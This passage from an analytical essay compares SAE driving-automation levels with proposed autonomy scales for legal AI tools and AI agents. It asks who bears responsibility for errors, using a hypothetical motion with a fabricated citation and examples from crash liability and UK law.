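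These results come close to demonstrating a moral crumple zone experimentally, since participants could see the driver's difficulty and it didn't change their verdict. As is usual in such studies, the participants were answering questions about an invented crash, not serving as jurors. The results don't establish who *should* answer for a crash, but they do suggest that, without a rule to the contrary, people will blame the human who was meant to take over.

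### Level 3: promises from carmakers

Some carmakers promised to accept liability themselves, though Ryan had expected them to push Level 3 liability onto drivers. Volvo announced in 2015 that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. In 2022 Mercedes-Benz told journalists that it would take responsibility for crashes that its Level 3 feature, Drive Pilot, caused while driving. The Mercedes-Benz promise did not cover drivers who neglected their own duties, for example by ignoring a request to take over.

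These promises are clearer than anything in the level definitions, but a statement to the press is a weak basis for a court claim. National law also limits their effect. In Germany, where Mercedes first sold Drive Pilot, a car's registered keeper is strictly liable to victims, and the keeper's insurer normally pays, whether a person or the system was driving. A manufacturer's promise therefore mainly affects who bears the cost in the end. Since 2017, German law has allowed the user of such a feature to look away from the road but has required the user to stay ready to take over.

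Few crashes will test who is responsible at Level 3, because carmakers have been withdrawing the features. heise's *Autonomous Driving* described BMW and Mercedes as the only makers offering Level 3 in early 2026, at a high price. BMW's version cost €6,000 and worked on motorways with separated carriageways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW planned to drop it from the 7 Series in late April 2026, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. According to S&P Global (2026), Stellantis had shelved its programme in 2025, and Mercedes was expected to drop Drive Pilot from its revised S-Class and EQS in 2026, even after raising the system's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h.

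Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that the 2026 S-Class in the US would instead have a "Level 2++" system. Customers who move from the old car to the new one may get automation that works in more places, but they have to watch the road again. Ryan imagined carmakers staying at Level 3 to keep drivers accountable, but Level 2 keeps drivers more accountable than Level 3 does.

The retreat may be temporary. Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph. Volkswagen has a permit to test Level 3 in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans an eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). For now, there is very little evidence about who pays for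 crashes at Level 3, where Valvoda and colleagues see the most uncertainty.

### Level 4: the company that runs the cars

The person inside a driverless taxi is a passenger, and regulators have dealt with the company that operates the taxi. In October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had already been hit by another vehicle.

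California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 without waiting for anyone to be hurt. Several of the cars had entered a construction closure on a freeway, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that there had been no collisions or injuries. After the ban, Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), but its cars kept running on city streets.

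Level 4 cars are the best support for the idea that responsibility follows the level, but even here the law had to change. California police write traffic tickets to drivers, and a driverless car has no driver to ticket. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice of noncompliance to the company instead. That law changed who answered for an illegal turn, although the cars stayed at Level 4.

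### The UK's answer: legal roles instead of levels

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes much further. It creates roles and gives each one duties, rather than attaching liability to the SAE levels.

The first question under the Act is whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A feature that needs constant supervision fails this test, however much of the driving it does, and its user remains an ordinary driver. For a vehicle that passes, the Act provides for three roles:

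- The *authorised self-driving entity* is the company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. It must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the test, and the regulator can fine it if it fails to meet its obligations.
- The *user-in-charge* is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while the feature is on.
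- The *licensed operator* oversees journeys in vehicles that need no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis.

The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat has committed no offence. They still have a driver's other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

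The immunity can end after a *transition demand*, the Act's version of the request to intervene, which requires the user-in-charge to take control of the vehicle within a set period. The immunity lasts until that period ends, whether or not the user has taken the wheel. The period must be long enough for a person to prepare and take control, and the vehicle must be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond.

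Uber's vehicle in Tempe gave 0.2 seconds' warning when it handed over control. A vehicle that did this could not meet the UK requirements. A user-in-charge would still have been in the transition period at impact, and the authorised self-driving entity would have had to answer to the regulator for the driving.

The Act deals mainly with criminal and regulatory responsibility. For compensation, an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove which software error or lapse of attention caused the injury. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

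Drivers have had little chance to use the immunity so far. The Act became law in May 2024, but its main scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots of driverless services from spring 2026. The roles are therefore carefully drafted but untested in court. Disputes will probably be about the facts, such as whether a transition period was long enough for an ordinary person who had been reading for an hour to take back control.

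### How far responsibility follows the level

Ryan's pattern is roughly right at Level 4 but too simple at Level 2, and it has hardly been tested at Level 3. The Tempe crash is hard to fit into any version of the pattern. Judging only by the level Uber was aiming for, one would have expected the company to face criminal charges, but the operator's instructions would have suggested Vasquez instead.

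The instructions were the better guide to who was responsible. In these cases, responsibility fell on whoever had been assigned a duty. Uber's procedures required Vasquez to watch the road, product liability law required Tesla to answer for its design, and California's permits made Waymo answerable for its fleet. A level makes responsibility clear only where a law or contract assigns a duty to the role the level describes.

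Giving a driver a duty does not by itself make it fair to hold them responsible for a crash. The UK scheme gives the user-in-charge a duty to take over, but it also requires the vehicle to allow enough time to do so. A driver supervising a Level 2 feature has that duty from the moment the feature is switched on, with no guarantee of a warning.

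## Existing scales of automation for legal work and AI agents

If responsibility follows assigned duties, a scale for legal AI must state the human's role to help determine who is responsible for an error. Writers have proposed several scales for legal tools and others for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a database. Some scales grade the machine's ability, some the share of the work it does, and some the human's role, while others mix these.

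### Eliot's seven levels of AI legal reasoning

Lance Eliot, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, wanted buyers to be able to compare legal software and see through vendors' exaggerated claims. Eliot (2020), in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, proposed seven levels:

| Level | Eliot's examples | What the system does | Status in 2020 |
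|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Manual, paper-based work | Nothing | In use |
| 1: Simple assistance | Word processing, spreadsheets, online legal documents | Assists | Widely in use |
| 2: Advanced assistance | Query-style language processing, machine learning for case prediction | Assists | Some in use |
| 3: Semi-autonomous | Knowledge-based systems and machine learning for legal reasoning | Assists | Mostly prototypes and research |
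| 4: Domain autonomous | Works in one legal domain only | Advises | None yet |
| 5: Fully autonomous | Works across all legal domains | Advises | None yet |
| 6: Superhuman | Exceeds human legal reasoning | More than advises | Indeterminate |

Eliot took the numbering from J3016, which he called a "gold standard". He also borrowed its operational design domain for his Level 4, where the system works alone but only in a particular area, such as bankruptcy or immigration law. He admitted that lawyers have no agreed list of such areas, and that a vendor could pick one so narrow that autonomy in it would be trivial.

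He quotes the J3016 definitions, in which the Level 2 driver supervises and the Level 3 user responds to requests, but his own levels assign the human no such duties. They sort tools mainly by technology and ability, without specifying who must catch errors. Machine-learning case prediction, for instance, is at Level 2 regardless of who checks it. Suppose a lawyer at one insurance company compares each prediction with past cases before she recommends a settlement, while another company lets the same software set its offers without review. Both companies have a Level 2 tool, but only the first has someone who could catch a bad prediction.

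Eliot comes close to saying explicitly that his levels don't measure the human's role. He imagines a law office that does a task by hand although software for it exists, and says it would be wrong to rate the task at Level 0. He prefers the levels to describe the general state of the technology, not one office's practice. His Level 6 also makes sense only if the levels measure ability. J3016 stops at Level 5 because at that level the human has no driving left to do.

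The scale divides roles only once, with the software assisting a human up to Level 3 and working unaided from Level 4. This division does not specify whether the assisted lawyer should check every line or wait for a warning.

The boundaries between levels are vague even as a measure of ability. The scale puts machine learning that predicts cases at Level 2 and machine learning for legal reasoning at Level 3, though predicting a case arguably involves legal reasoning. Eliot relied on a "reasonableness test", a sensible reading of the levels' spirit and intent, rather than a precise criterion. He suggested that a standards body might one day certify products, and he expected arguments over ratings because vendors would want the higher one.

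*Shedding Light on Artificial Intelligence in the Law*, his summary for the Oxford Law Blogs, calls for a "numeric Richter scale" of legal AI. He gives the example of two e-discovery tools, which search the documents that parties must disclose in a lawsuit. A buyer could tell that the Level 3 product was more autonomous than the Level 2 one, but would not know whether a lawyer had to read the documents the tool had set aside.

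Eliot addressed responsibility separately, in *Authorized and Unauthorized Practices of Law* (2020), which sets his levels against nine factors, including the duty of care, malpractice and legal liability. These factors concern who may practise law, and none covers who reviews the software's output. He also warned that a vendor who advertised a tool as Level 4 might face liability if it did not qualify.

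### Two scales from vendors

In 2021, the legal technology news site Artificial Lawyer published a document-review scale by Seymour, the chief operating officer of Della, which sold document-review software. Seymour put most tools of the time at Level 1 and rated Della's own as a mixture of Levels 2 and 3, depending on how a customer set it up and how far the customer trusted it with the task. The same software can therefore have different levels in different offices, which is closer to J3016 than anything in Eliot's scale.

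Seymour also argued that a lawyer should not need the client's consent to use a tool at Level 2 or below, just as a taxi driver doesn't ask passengers before using assisted braking. From Level 3 up, the lawyer probably should ask for consent, because the operator no longer controls the output.

*How Autonomous is Your Legal AI Assistant?* (Lewis, 2023) sets out five levels of autonomy for contract review. Lewis is chief executive of LegalOn, another vendor, which sells contract-review software. Lewis called the exercise "somewhat self-serving" and believed it was the first of its kind, although Eliot and Seymour had both proposed scales earlier.

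- At Level 1, assistance, the software recognises types of contract and clause.
- At Level 2, enhanced assistance, it extracts information, such as a two-year term.
- At Level 3, conditional automation, it finds problems and drafts solutions, which a lawyer must review and approve.
- At Level 4, high automation, it handles some contracts in full, and nobody needs to review those line by line.
- At Level 5, full autonomy, it handles all types of contract, while humans may still oversee policy and quality.

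Levels 1 and 2 of the scale differ in what the software can do with a contract, but Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a lawyer has to read the result.

Lewis put LegalOn's own product at Level 3 and used SAE's name for that level, but a lawyer who must approve every solution is doing a Level 2 job. Valvoda and colleagues made the same mistake, and here it makes the product sound more advanced than it is. Lewis does say plainly that the lawyer must stay engaged, but a customer who saw only the label might not know that.

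### Scales that start from the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the human. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. It is a design decision, so a very capable agent can have low autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action. Their five levels are five roles for the user:

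| Level and role | Division of work | Controls the design must include |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | User-managed planning; the user invokes or approves each action |
| 2: Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can edit the agent's work or take over | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
| 3: Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond simple approval |
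| 4: Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or before a consequential action | Requests for approval, on conditions the user can set |
| 5: Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues show that the user's role can change while the agent's model and tools stay the same. They follow one imaginary agent through all five levels as it handles the same request, which is to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1 the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At Level 3 the agent checks its references with the user. At Level 4 it asks for passwords and for approval of the report's format, so a false reference could get into the report without anyone having looked at it.

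A lawyer can learn much more from this scale than from Eliot's, especially from its controls, which start to describe the power a person needs to prevent an error. An approver may still lack the time or information to use that power. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at Level 4.

The paper's test for measuring autonomy fits its definition of autonomy less well. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then gradually increases user involvement until the agent reaches a set score. This measures how much help the agent needs, which is closer to capability than to design.

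Making the human's role explicit would meet a need. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and evaluate agents, cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role. Some misunderstood when a human needed to take over.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) directly adapts the SAE levels, grading autonomy from A.0 to A.5. At A.2 the system performs a range of tasks, but its principal (the person or group directing it) must stay engaged and ready to take control at any time. At A.3 it performs most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it performs all tasks in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight.

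This mixes the share of work with the human's role, and in legal work the two often indicate different levels. If a drafting tool writes 95% of a brief and a lawyer checks every sentence, the share of work suggests A.3 but the checking suggests A.2.

Autonomy is one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions. The others are efficacy (how much the system can affect its environment), the complexity of its goals and the generality of its abilities. Efficacy depends partly on whether the system must act through people. In what they call a mediated environment, it can affect the outside world only that way. A drafting tool whose briefs a lawyer must file works in such an environment. Direct access to the court's filing system would raise the tool's efficacy, even if its writing did not improve.

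### Separating capability from permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives each AI agent at the oil company ExxonMobil two grades, one for what it can do (C1 to C5) and one for what the organisation allows it to do (A1 to A5). The same distinction applies to a junior lawyer, who may be able to negotiate a lease but still need a partner's approval before sending it.

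Reviewers first assess capability, which determines the highest level they can permit. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if not, move down a level and ask again. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a human invokes the agent for each small task, the organisation should not deploy the system.

One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a whole repair, which puts its capability at C4, but the company limits its permission to A3, where a human supervises and approves consequential actions. An unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. A second system helps engineers who deal with about 20,000 field reports a year. Its capability is C3, and its permission level of A2 allows it only to advise.

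Zheng and colleagues criticise scales modelled on SAE's for conflating capability with permission. The criticism is fair to Eliot's scale and to Lewis's lower levels. It is less fair to J3016, which grades the assigned role rather than the machine's performance.

Their second case also has a weak point. They argue that at A2 a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation, so the human stays fully accountable. But they also say that nobody can independently check this system's outputs against an external truth. The engineers can rely on their own expertise, which may often be enough. When it isn't, limiting the software to advice makes an engineer accountable for an error she had no good way of detecting.

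### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) reject the idea of a single spectrum of autonomy. They criticise the EU's AI Act and other official frameworks for describing systems with "varying levels of autonomy", which they call a fallacy. They see the move from a chatbot to an agent as a structural change.

A chatbot only produces text. In an agent, a surrounding program treats the model's text as an instruction to a tool, runs the tool, feeds the result back to the model and repeats the cycle until some condition ends it. A chatbot might draft an email to opposing counsel, but a lawyer has to send it. An agent using the same model, with access to the firm's email account, could send the message, read the reply and answer it. Osmond and Jego want regulators to look at the developer's decisions about which tools the program may call and what it may access.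 A scale that distinguishes the two systems only by how much a human is present would miss those decisions.

The objection is strong against any scale that gives a system one number and treats that number as its risk, but weaker against scales based on roles. Osmond and Jego themselves describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action. Developers can put that step before every action, a few actions or none, and the human's job differs in each case. Numbered levels can also mark differences in kind rather than degree. In driving automation, for example, the job of monitoring the road passes from the driver to the system between Levels 2 and 3.

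The best reply accepts half of the objection and adds a second axis. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep Feng and colleagues' five roles and grade separately what the agent can see and change, which they call agency:

1. The agent only reasons about and drafts from material it is given.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a checker for missing fields in a form.
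3. It can read outside sources but not change them. Their example is an agent that searches a case-law database and writes a memo with citations.
4. It can make changes that are easy to undo, such as creating a draft case note for a caseworker to amend.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as submitting a filing that only a formal cancellation or an appeal can reverse.

Autonomy concerns whether a human must approve a filing, and agency concerns whether anyone can undo it. A lawyer's approval does not make a filing easier to withdraw. Safin and Balta argue that the two axes constrain each other. The less chance a human has to correct mistakes, the less the agent should be able to change. A read-only agent that monitors new legislation might run almost unattended, while one that files documents needs human involvement at the consequential steps. They present this as a qualitative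 sketch and give no formula for how much agency a given role can support.

A single scale can also include the change of structure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines its levels by what a system may do without a human at the moment of action. The system may use tools starting at level three, take actions starting at level four and delegate work starting at level five. A firm using that scale could see the level at which a system is first allowed to act.

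### One contract-review tool on three scales

Suppose a company uses a tool that compares suppliers' contracts with the company's standard terms, marks the problem clauses and drafts replacements. At first, a lawyer reads every contract and edits the drafts before anything goes out. Later, without changing the software, the company lets the tool return routine confidentiality agreements by itself and refer a clause to the lawyer only when its instructions do not cover it.

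| Scale | The lawyer reads and edits everything | The tool returns routine agreements itself |
|---|---|---|
| Eliot | 3: Semi-autonomous | 3: Semi-autonomous |
| Lewis | 3: Conditional automation | 4: High automation |
| Feng and colleagues | 2: Collaborator | 4: Approver |

Eliot's rating takes some judgment, since one could argue for Level 2 or, in the narrow field of confidentiality agreements, Level 4. Whichever level is right, the rating stays the same when the lawyer stops reading, because the technology has not changed. Lewis's rating and Feng and colleagues' rating both change. Zheng and colleagues' pair of grades would show this change most directly, because the capability grade stays the same while the permission grade rises from A2 (advice only) to at least A3.

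## Translating the driving terms into legal work

The argument's third premise is that the criteria for sorting driving features can also sort legal tools. Most of the driving terms have a usable legal counterpart, as long as the software has one bounded task. The safe stop is the weakest match. Roads and courts also differ in ways that make a person's role at the same level easier or harder.

One example can test all the terms. A homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof. The builder's lawyer thinks the homeowner sued too late and wants to file a motion (a written request to the court) to dismiss the claim, with twenty citations to past decisions. The lawyer's firm has software that can find the decisions, write the argument and file the motion. Citation 14 refers to a decision that does not exist.

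| Driving term | Legal counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic driving task | One bounded task, such as producing this motion | Good |
| Steering and speed | Finding the decisions and writing the text | Loose |
| Watching and responding | Noticing and fixing a false citation, a missing fact or a change in the law | Good for the duty, poor for its difficulty |
| Operational design domain | Jurisdiction, document type, language and stakes | Good, with blurred edges |
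| Fallback | Who completes or withdraws the motion | Good |
| Request to intervene | A specific flag, or a refusal | Good, if it comes in time |
| Minimal risk condition (safe stop) | Not filing, not signing or not deciding | Poor near a deadline |

### One task, not legal practice

SAE International divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort covers deciding whether, when and where to travel. Tactical effort covers manoeuvres such as overtaking, and operational effort covers split-second corrections to the steering and brakes. The dynamic driving task excludes strategic effort.

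The work on a motion divides in much the same way. Whether to ask for dismissal or offer a settlement is a strategic choice for the client and the lawyer. Choosing and ordering the arguments is tactical, and wording the sentences is operational. Software can take over the tactical and operational work while the client still decides what the case should aim for.

"Legal practice" as a whole is too broad to grade. Eliot set the scope of his levels as all forms of legal reasoning and soon had trouble with it, because lawyers also do work, such as adding up billable hours, that is hardly legal reasoning. Level 5 loses its meaning too. In driving, it means the system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could. No lawyer handles everything from disputes over leaking roofs to patents, so there is no human standard for a Level 5 legal tool.

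Steering and speed, which must be controlled continuously in a car, have only loose equivalents in legal work. A driving feature is at Level 1 if it controls one of them and at Level 2 if it controls both. The nearest legal equivalents are finding court decisions and writing text, but one could just as well divide the work on a motion into five parts. The choice of division matters little, because the human has to watch everything at both levels.

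Systems that only warn the driver fall outside the levels because they do none of the driving and, in SAE International's words, do not "change the driver's role". A citation checker that marks citation 14 in red is the legal equivalent. A lawyer who uses the checker but writes the motion herself is at Level 0, however good the checker is.

### Noticing what is wrong

J3016 separates watching the surroundings from watching how well the feature performs, and a Level 2 driver does both. A lawyer reviewing the motion needs to do both too. The false citation 14 is a fault in the draft, but other problems can arise outside it. A higher court might overrule the case in citation 6 the day before filing. The client's emails may contain a fact missing from the draft, such as a written promise by the builder to repair the roof, which could give the homeowner more time to sue. A lawyer who checks only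 what is in the draft could miss that promise even after catching the false citation.

The law can change with every new court decision. Valvoda and colleagues name this as an obstacle for older legal software, whose rules people wrote by hand. A tool's correct answer about citation 6 can become wrong within a day, so someone has to check it shortly before filing.

The duty of oversight translates well from driving to law, but it is harder to carry out in legal work. A fabricated citation looks like any other until the lawyer searches for it, and an omitted promise leaves nothing on the page to notice.

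Since a Level 3 user only has to respond to alerts and evident failures, a lawyer at Level 3 could work on another case until the system flags a problem. If she has to notice a problem with citation 14 without an alert, she is working at Level 2, regardless of how the vendor labels the product.

J3016 uses the term "monitoring the user" for assessing whether people are doing the job assigned to them, which is useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3. The firm might log which decisions the lawyer opened before she approved the motion. It could then tell if she had opened none of them, but not whether she understood the ones she opened.

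### Where the tool should work

The software's domain might be motions to dismiss late claims, in the civil courts of one state, in English, for claims under $100,000. J3016 treats such a list as a single domain, and every condition has to hold. If the case moves to a federal court, the software is outside its domain even though the language and type of document are the same.

SAE International accepts that makers may limit a domain for business reasons, including risk management. A firm can limit the size of the claim for the same reasons, even though the software would write the same motion for a claim of ten million dollars.

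Anyone buying legal software can also check whether it refuses requests outside its domain, as a Level 3 or 4 system must. Makers design Level 3 and 4 driving features not to switch on outside their domains. A chatbot that will draft a motion for any court in the world cannot be at Level 3 or 4, however accurate it is. Listing the supported courts in the manual is not enough if the software still accepts requests about other courts.

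The limits of a legal domain are harder to detect than those of a road. A car can use a map to check whether it is on a motorway. But whether the roof dispute is still a simple case of a late claim, given the builder's written promise, is itself a legal question. The software could answer it wrongly and continue outside its domain without warning anyone.

A narrow domain also makes a high level easier to reach. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Similarly, software that fills in one court's standard form might reach Level 4 long before a far more sophisticated tool for writing motions. SAE International states that the levels do not rank features by merit or sophistication, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. Legal buyers would need to know this, because vendors of Level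 4 products are unlikely to tell them.

### When the tool cannot finish

J3016 treats driving, fallback and reaching a safe stop as separate functions, because a system that can do one may be unable to do another. Software that writes good motions may likewise be bad at fixing a flawed one. For example, it might delete a citation but leave in the argument that depended on it, which now has no support.

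At Level 3, the human provides the fallback and chooses whether to continue the task or stop. A driver can take the wheel and carry on, or stop the car. Similarly, a lawyer who learns that a citation in her motion is false can replace it with a real decision and finish the motion, or withdraw the motion.

The request to intervene has to alert the lawyer that she needs to step in now. A note that the software could not find citation 14 in the database does this, and so does a refusal to draft for an unfamiliar court. A notice under every draft saying that AI can make mistakes does not, because it leaves her to supervise the tool, which puts her at Level 2.

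The request also has to come early enough for the lawyer to act on it. A Level 3 car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert, but a lawyer may need hours to find a replacement and rework the argument. A flag ten minutes before the deadline helps her little more than Uber's last-moment alert helped Rafaela Vasquez.

Some questions from the software are not requests to intervene. SAE International describes a Level 4 car that stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car is still doing all the driving. Similarly, the software might ask the lawyer when the homeowner first noticed the leak, and then finish the motion by itself. If she never answers, the arrangement is at Level 4 if the software can still leave the client in a safe position, and at Level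 3 if only she can rescue the motion.

The safe stop is the hardest term to translate. Not filing does the client no harm a week before the deadline, but on the last day it may forfeit the chance to have the claim dismissed. A Level 4 tool would need another safe stop for that day, such as asking the court for more time. Unlike pulling a car over, this requires permission, which the court can refuse.

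For a judge, the equivalent of a safe stop would be to postpone the decision, and the delay would harm the parties. If the judge is deciding whether to release someone before trial, that person waits in jail. Valvoda and colleagues count procedural delay among the obstacles to access to justice.

### The motion at Levels 1 to 4

The same software can support four different arrangements for the motion, if the firm changes only the lawyer's duties.

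At Level 1, the firm lets the lawyer use the software only to find decisions. She reads them and drafts the motion herself. She will probably discover that citation 14 does not exist, because she has to read a decision to write about it properly.

At Level 2 (supervised automation), the software writes the whole motion. The lawyer has to check all twenty citations, the facts and any recent changes in the law, without being prompted, and correct any errors before she files. If she files without checking, she neglects her duty, as a Level 2 driver does when on the phone.

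At Level 3 (conditional automation), the software checks its own citations. The lawyer can do other work, but she must respond if the software flags a citation or if something is plainly wrong, such as a draft that names the wrong client. If she ignores the flag, the filing system can hold the motion, much as some Level 3 cars stop in their lane when the driver does not respond.

Suppose the software misses the false citation and issues no flag. The lawyer has done everything the firm asked of her, but the court may sanction her anyway, since the lawyer handling a case is responsible for the output. The firm has given her a Level 3 duty, while the court is holding her to a Level 2 duty. A firm could therefore create misplaced responsibility simply by telling its lawyers to wait for flags.

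At Level 4, high automation, the software finds that it cannot confirm citation 14, removes it and checks whether the argument still works. If it does, the software files the motion. If not, it takes whatever safe stop is available. No lawyer is on call for this motion, but someone at the firm decided that the software was fit for motions of this type and put it into service, a role that J3016 calls dispatching. If a false citation reaches the court, the firm cannot blame a careless reviewer, because it assigned no reviewer.

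#### Who sets the level

A vehicle's automation level depends on the maker's design and the instructions to the user. A law firm that buys general-purpose software writes many of the user instructions itself, so it does part of the maker's job.

J3016's rule for classifying features under test should not carry over to legal work. SAE International says that a feature designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 during road tests, even if a test driver has to supervise it. Under this rule, a firm could test motion-filing software with a lawyer checking every page and still call the arrangement Level 4. That may suit engineers, who want to classify the product, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know what the lawyer had to do. A legal version should therefore grade the arrangement actually in use.

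Translations can also keep the level numbers but change the human's role at each level. Eliot quotes a six-level scale for medical robots that its inventors modelled on the driving levels. At its Level 4, "high autonomy", the robot makes medical decisions under the supervision of a qualified doctor. At Level 4 of the driving scale, nobody has to supervise the car. A hospital lawyer who knew only the driving scale would wrongly conclude that the doctor did not have to supervise the robot.

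### Different levels at different stages

Producing a motion involves several kinds of work, and a single level can hide differences in how the software and the lawyer share each one. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. Their model divides a task into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting.

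The firm might divide the motion like this:

| Stage | What the software does | What the lawyer must do | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Searches for past decisions, and retries or stops if the search fails | Nothing | 4 |
| Analysing | Summarises each decision and flags doubtful summaries | Read the decision when a flag appears | 3 |
| Deciding | Proposes the arguments and the twenty citations | Review every proposal and correct it | 2 |
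| Acting | Nothing | File the motion | 0 |

J3016 gives each feature a single whole-number level, but one vehicle can have several features at different levels. The four stages are therefore best treated as four features.

The firm would probably call this a Level 2 tool, because the lawyer reviews every argument before she files. But suppose the search leaves out a recent decision that favours the homeowner. The lawyer reviews the arguments carefully and approves them, because nothing in front of her suggests that anything is missing. Supervising the deciding stage cannot make up for not supervising the gathering stage. She had the duty and the power to deal with the decision, but not the information. If the court later asks why she ignored it, the label "Level 2" would make the omission look like carelessness.

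The acting stage needs finer distinctions than the driving levels provide. Eliot reproduces a ten-step scale from Parasuraman and colleagues. At step 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At step 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time, and at step 7 it acts and then informs the human. If a lawyer is off sick, a step 5 system does not file her motion, because she is in the loop and has to approve it. A step 6 system files it at five o'clock unless she stops it, so she is only on the loop and her absence has the same effect as her approval.

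### More time and less feedback

A lawyer can usually pause before any harm occurs, whereas a driver has to notice a hazard while the car is moving towards it. A false citation in a draft does no harm until the lawyer files the motion, and before then she can check it against a database, taking breaks when she needs them. Supervision is therefore a more reasonable job in law than on a motorway. Some of the research that makes Level 2 look hopeless in cars is about people who must stay alert for a rare event, and it applies less directly to lawyers. This does not show how well lawyers check in practice.

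The pause also changes who should be responsible for a lack of time. Nobody could have given the driver in Tempe more time to react. But if the lawyer has ten minutes to check twenty citations, a partner, a client or a court set that limit, and whoever set it shares responsibility for what she missed.

The pause disappears if the software acts by itself, and some actions are hard to reverse. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score autonomy and reversibility separately for AI agents in general. They rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including these two and how widely harm could spread. One score of 3 makes the whole system high-risk, a rule they designed so that a low average cannot hide a 3. For example, an agent with eleven 1s and a 3 for irreversible actions is high-risk, although its average is about 1.2. By this measure,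 software that accepts a settlement offer for the builder could be high-risk even if a lawyer approves every acceptance.

A lawyer has more time than a driver but gets poorer feedback. A driver finds out about a mistake at once, while a legal error may stay hidden for months or forever. Few legal failures are evident, so the second half of the Level 3 duty, reacting to evident failures, rarely applies in legal work. A Level 3 legal tool therefore has to detect almost all of its own failures. Because of the delay, a lawyer can also approve bad motions for a year and grow more confident each time nobody questions one. By the time an error surfaces, the firm may be unable to reconstruct who checked what unless it kept records.

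Some errors are harder to undo than a false citation. According to Valvoda and colleagues, an appeal typically reconsiders only the legal arguments and takes the facts as the first court found them. Judges also consider only the violations that the parties put to them, so a judge is unlikely to add a claim that the software left out. Many errors never reach a judge, because disputes most commonly end in a settlement after the lawyers have exchanged their claims. A missing fact might cost the builder $20,000 in a settlement without anyone identifying the error.

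### Arguable answers, opponents and the price of checking

Software can only flag a failure that it can recognise, so Level 3 suits checking whether citation 14 exists much better than judging whether citation 6 helps a builder who promised repairs. The first question has a definite answer, while the second is what the two lawyers will argue about. The software could flag every point on which courts have disagreed, but in an interesting case that might be most of the motion, and the lawyer would again have to read everything.

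It is also harder to show that something went wrong when the answer is arguable. A crash is plainly a failure, but a lost motion may mean either that the software argued badly or that the builder had a weak case. Valvoda and colleagues think a lawyer's work is at least easier to measure than a judge's, since one can check whether the arguments convinced judges and other lawyers. That measure is still noisy for a single motion.

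Lawyers also have opponents. Other drivers mostly want to avoid a collision, but the homeowner's lawyer gains from the builder's mistakes. She may look up citation 14 and tell the judge what she finds, which gives the court a second check that roads lack. She may also exploit an error by producing the builder's written promise, if she has it, only after the builder's lawyer has committed to the argument.

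Average accuracy is a poor guide to safety when an opponent is looking for errors. If the software gets 99% of citations right and its errors are independent, a motion with twenty citations has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of containing a bad one, and the opponent needs to find only one. When a lawyer drafts a will, there is no opponent, and perhaps nobody outside the office will look for errors until it is too late to fix them.

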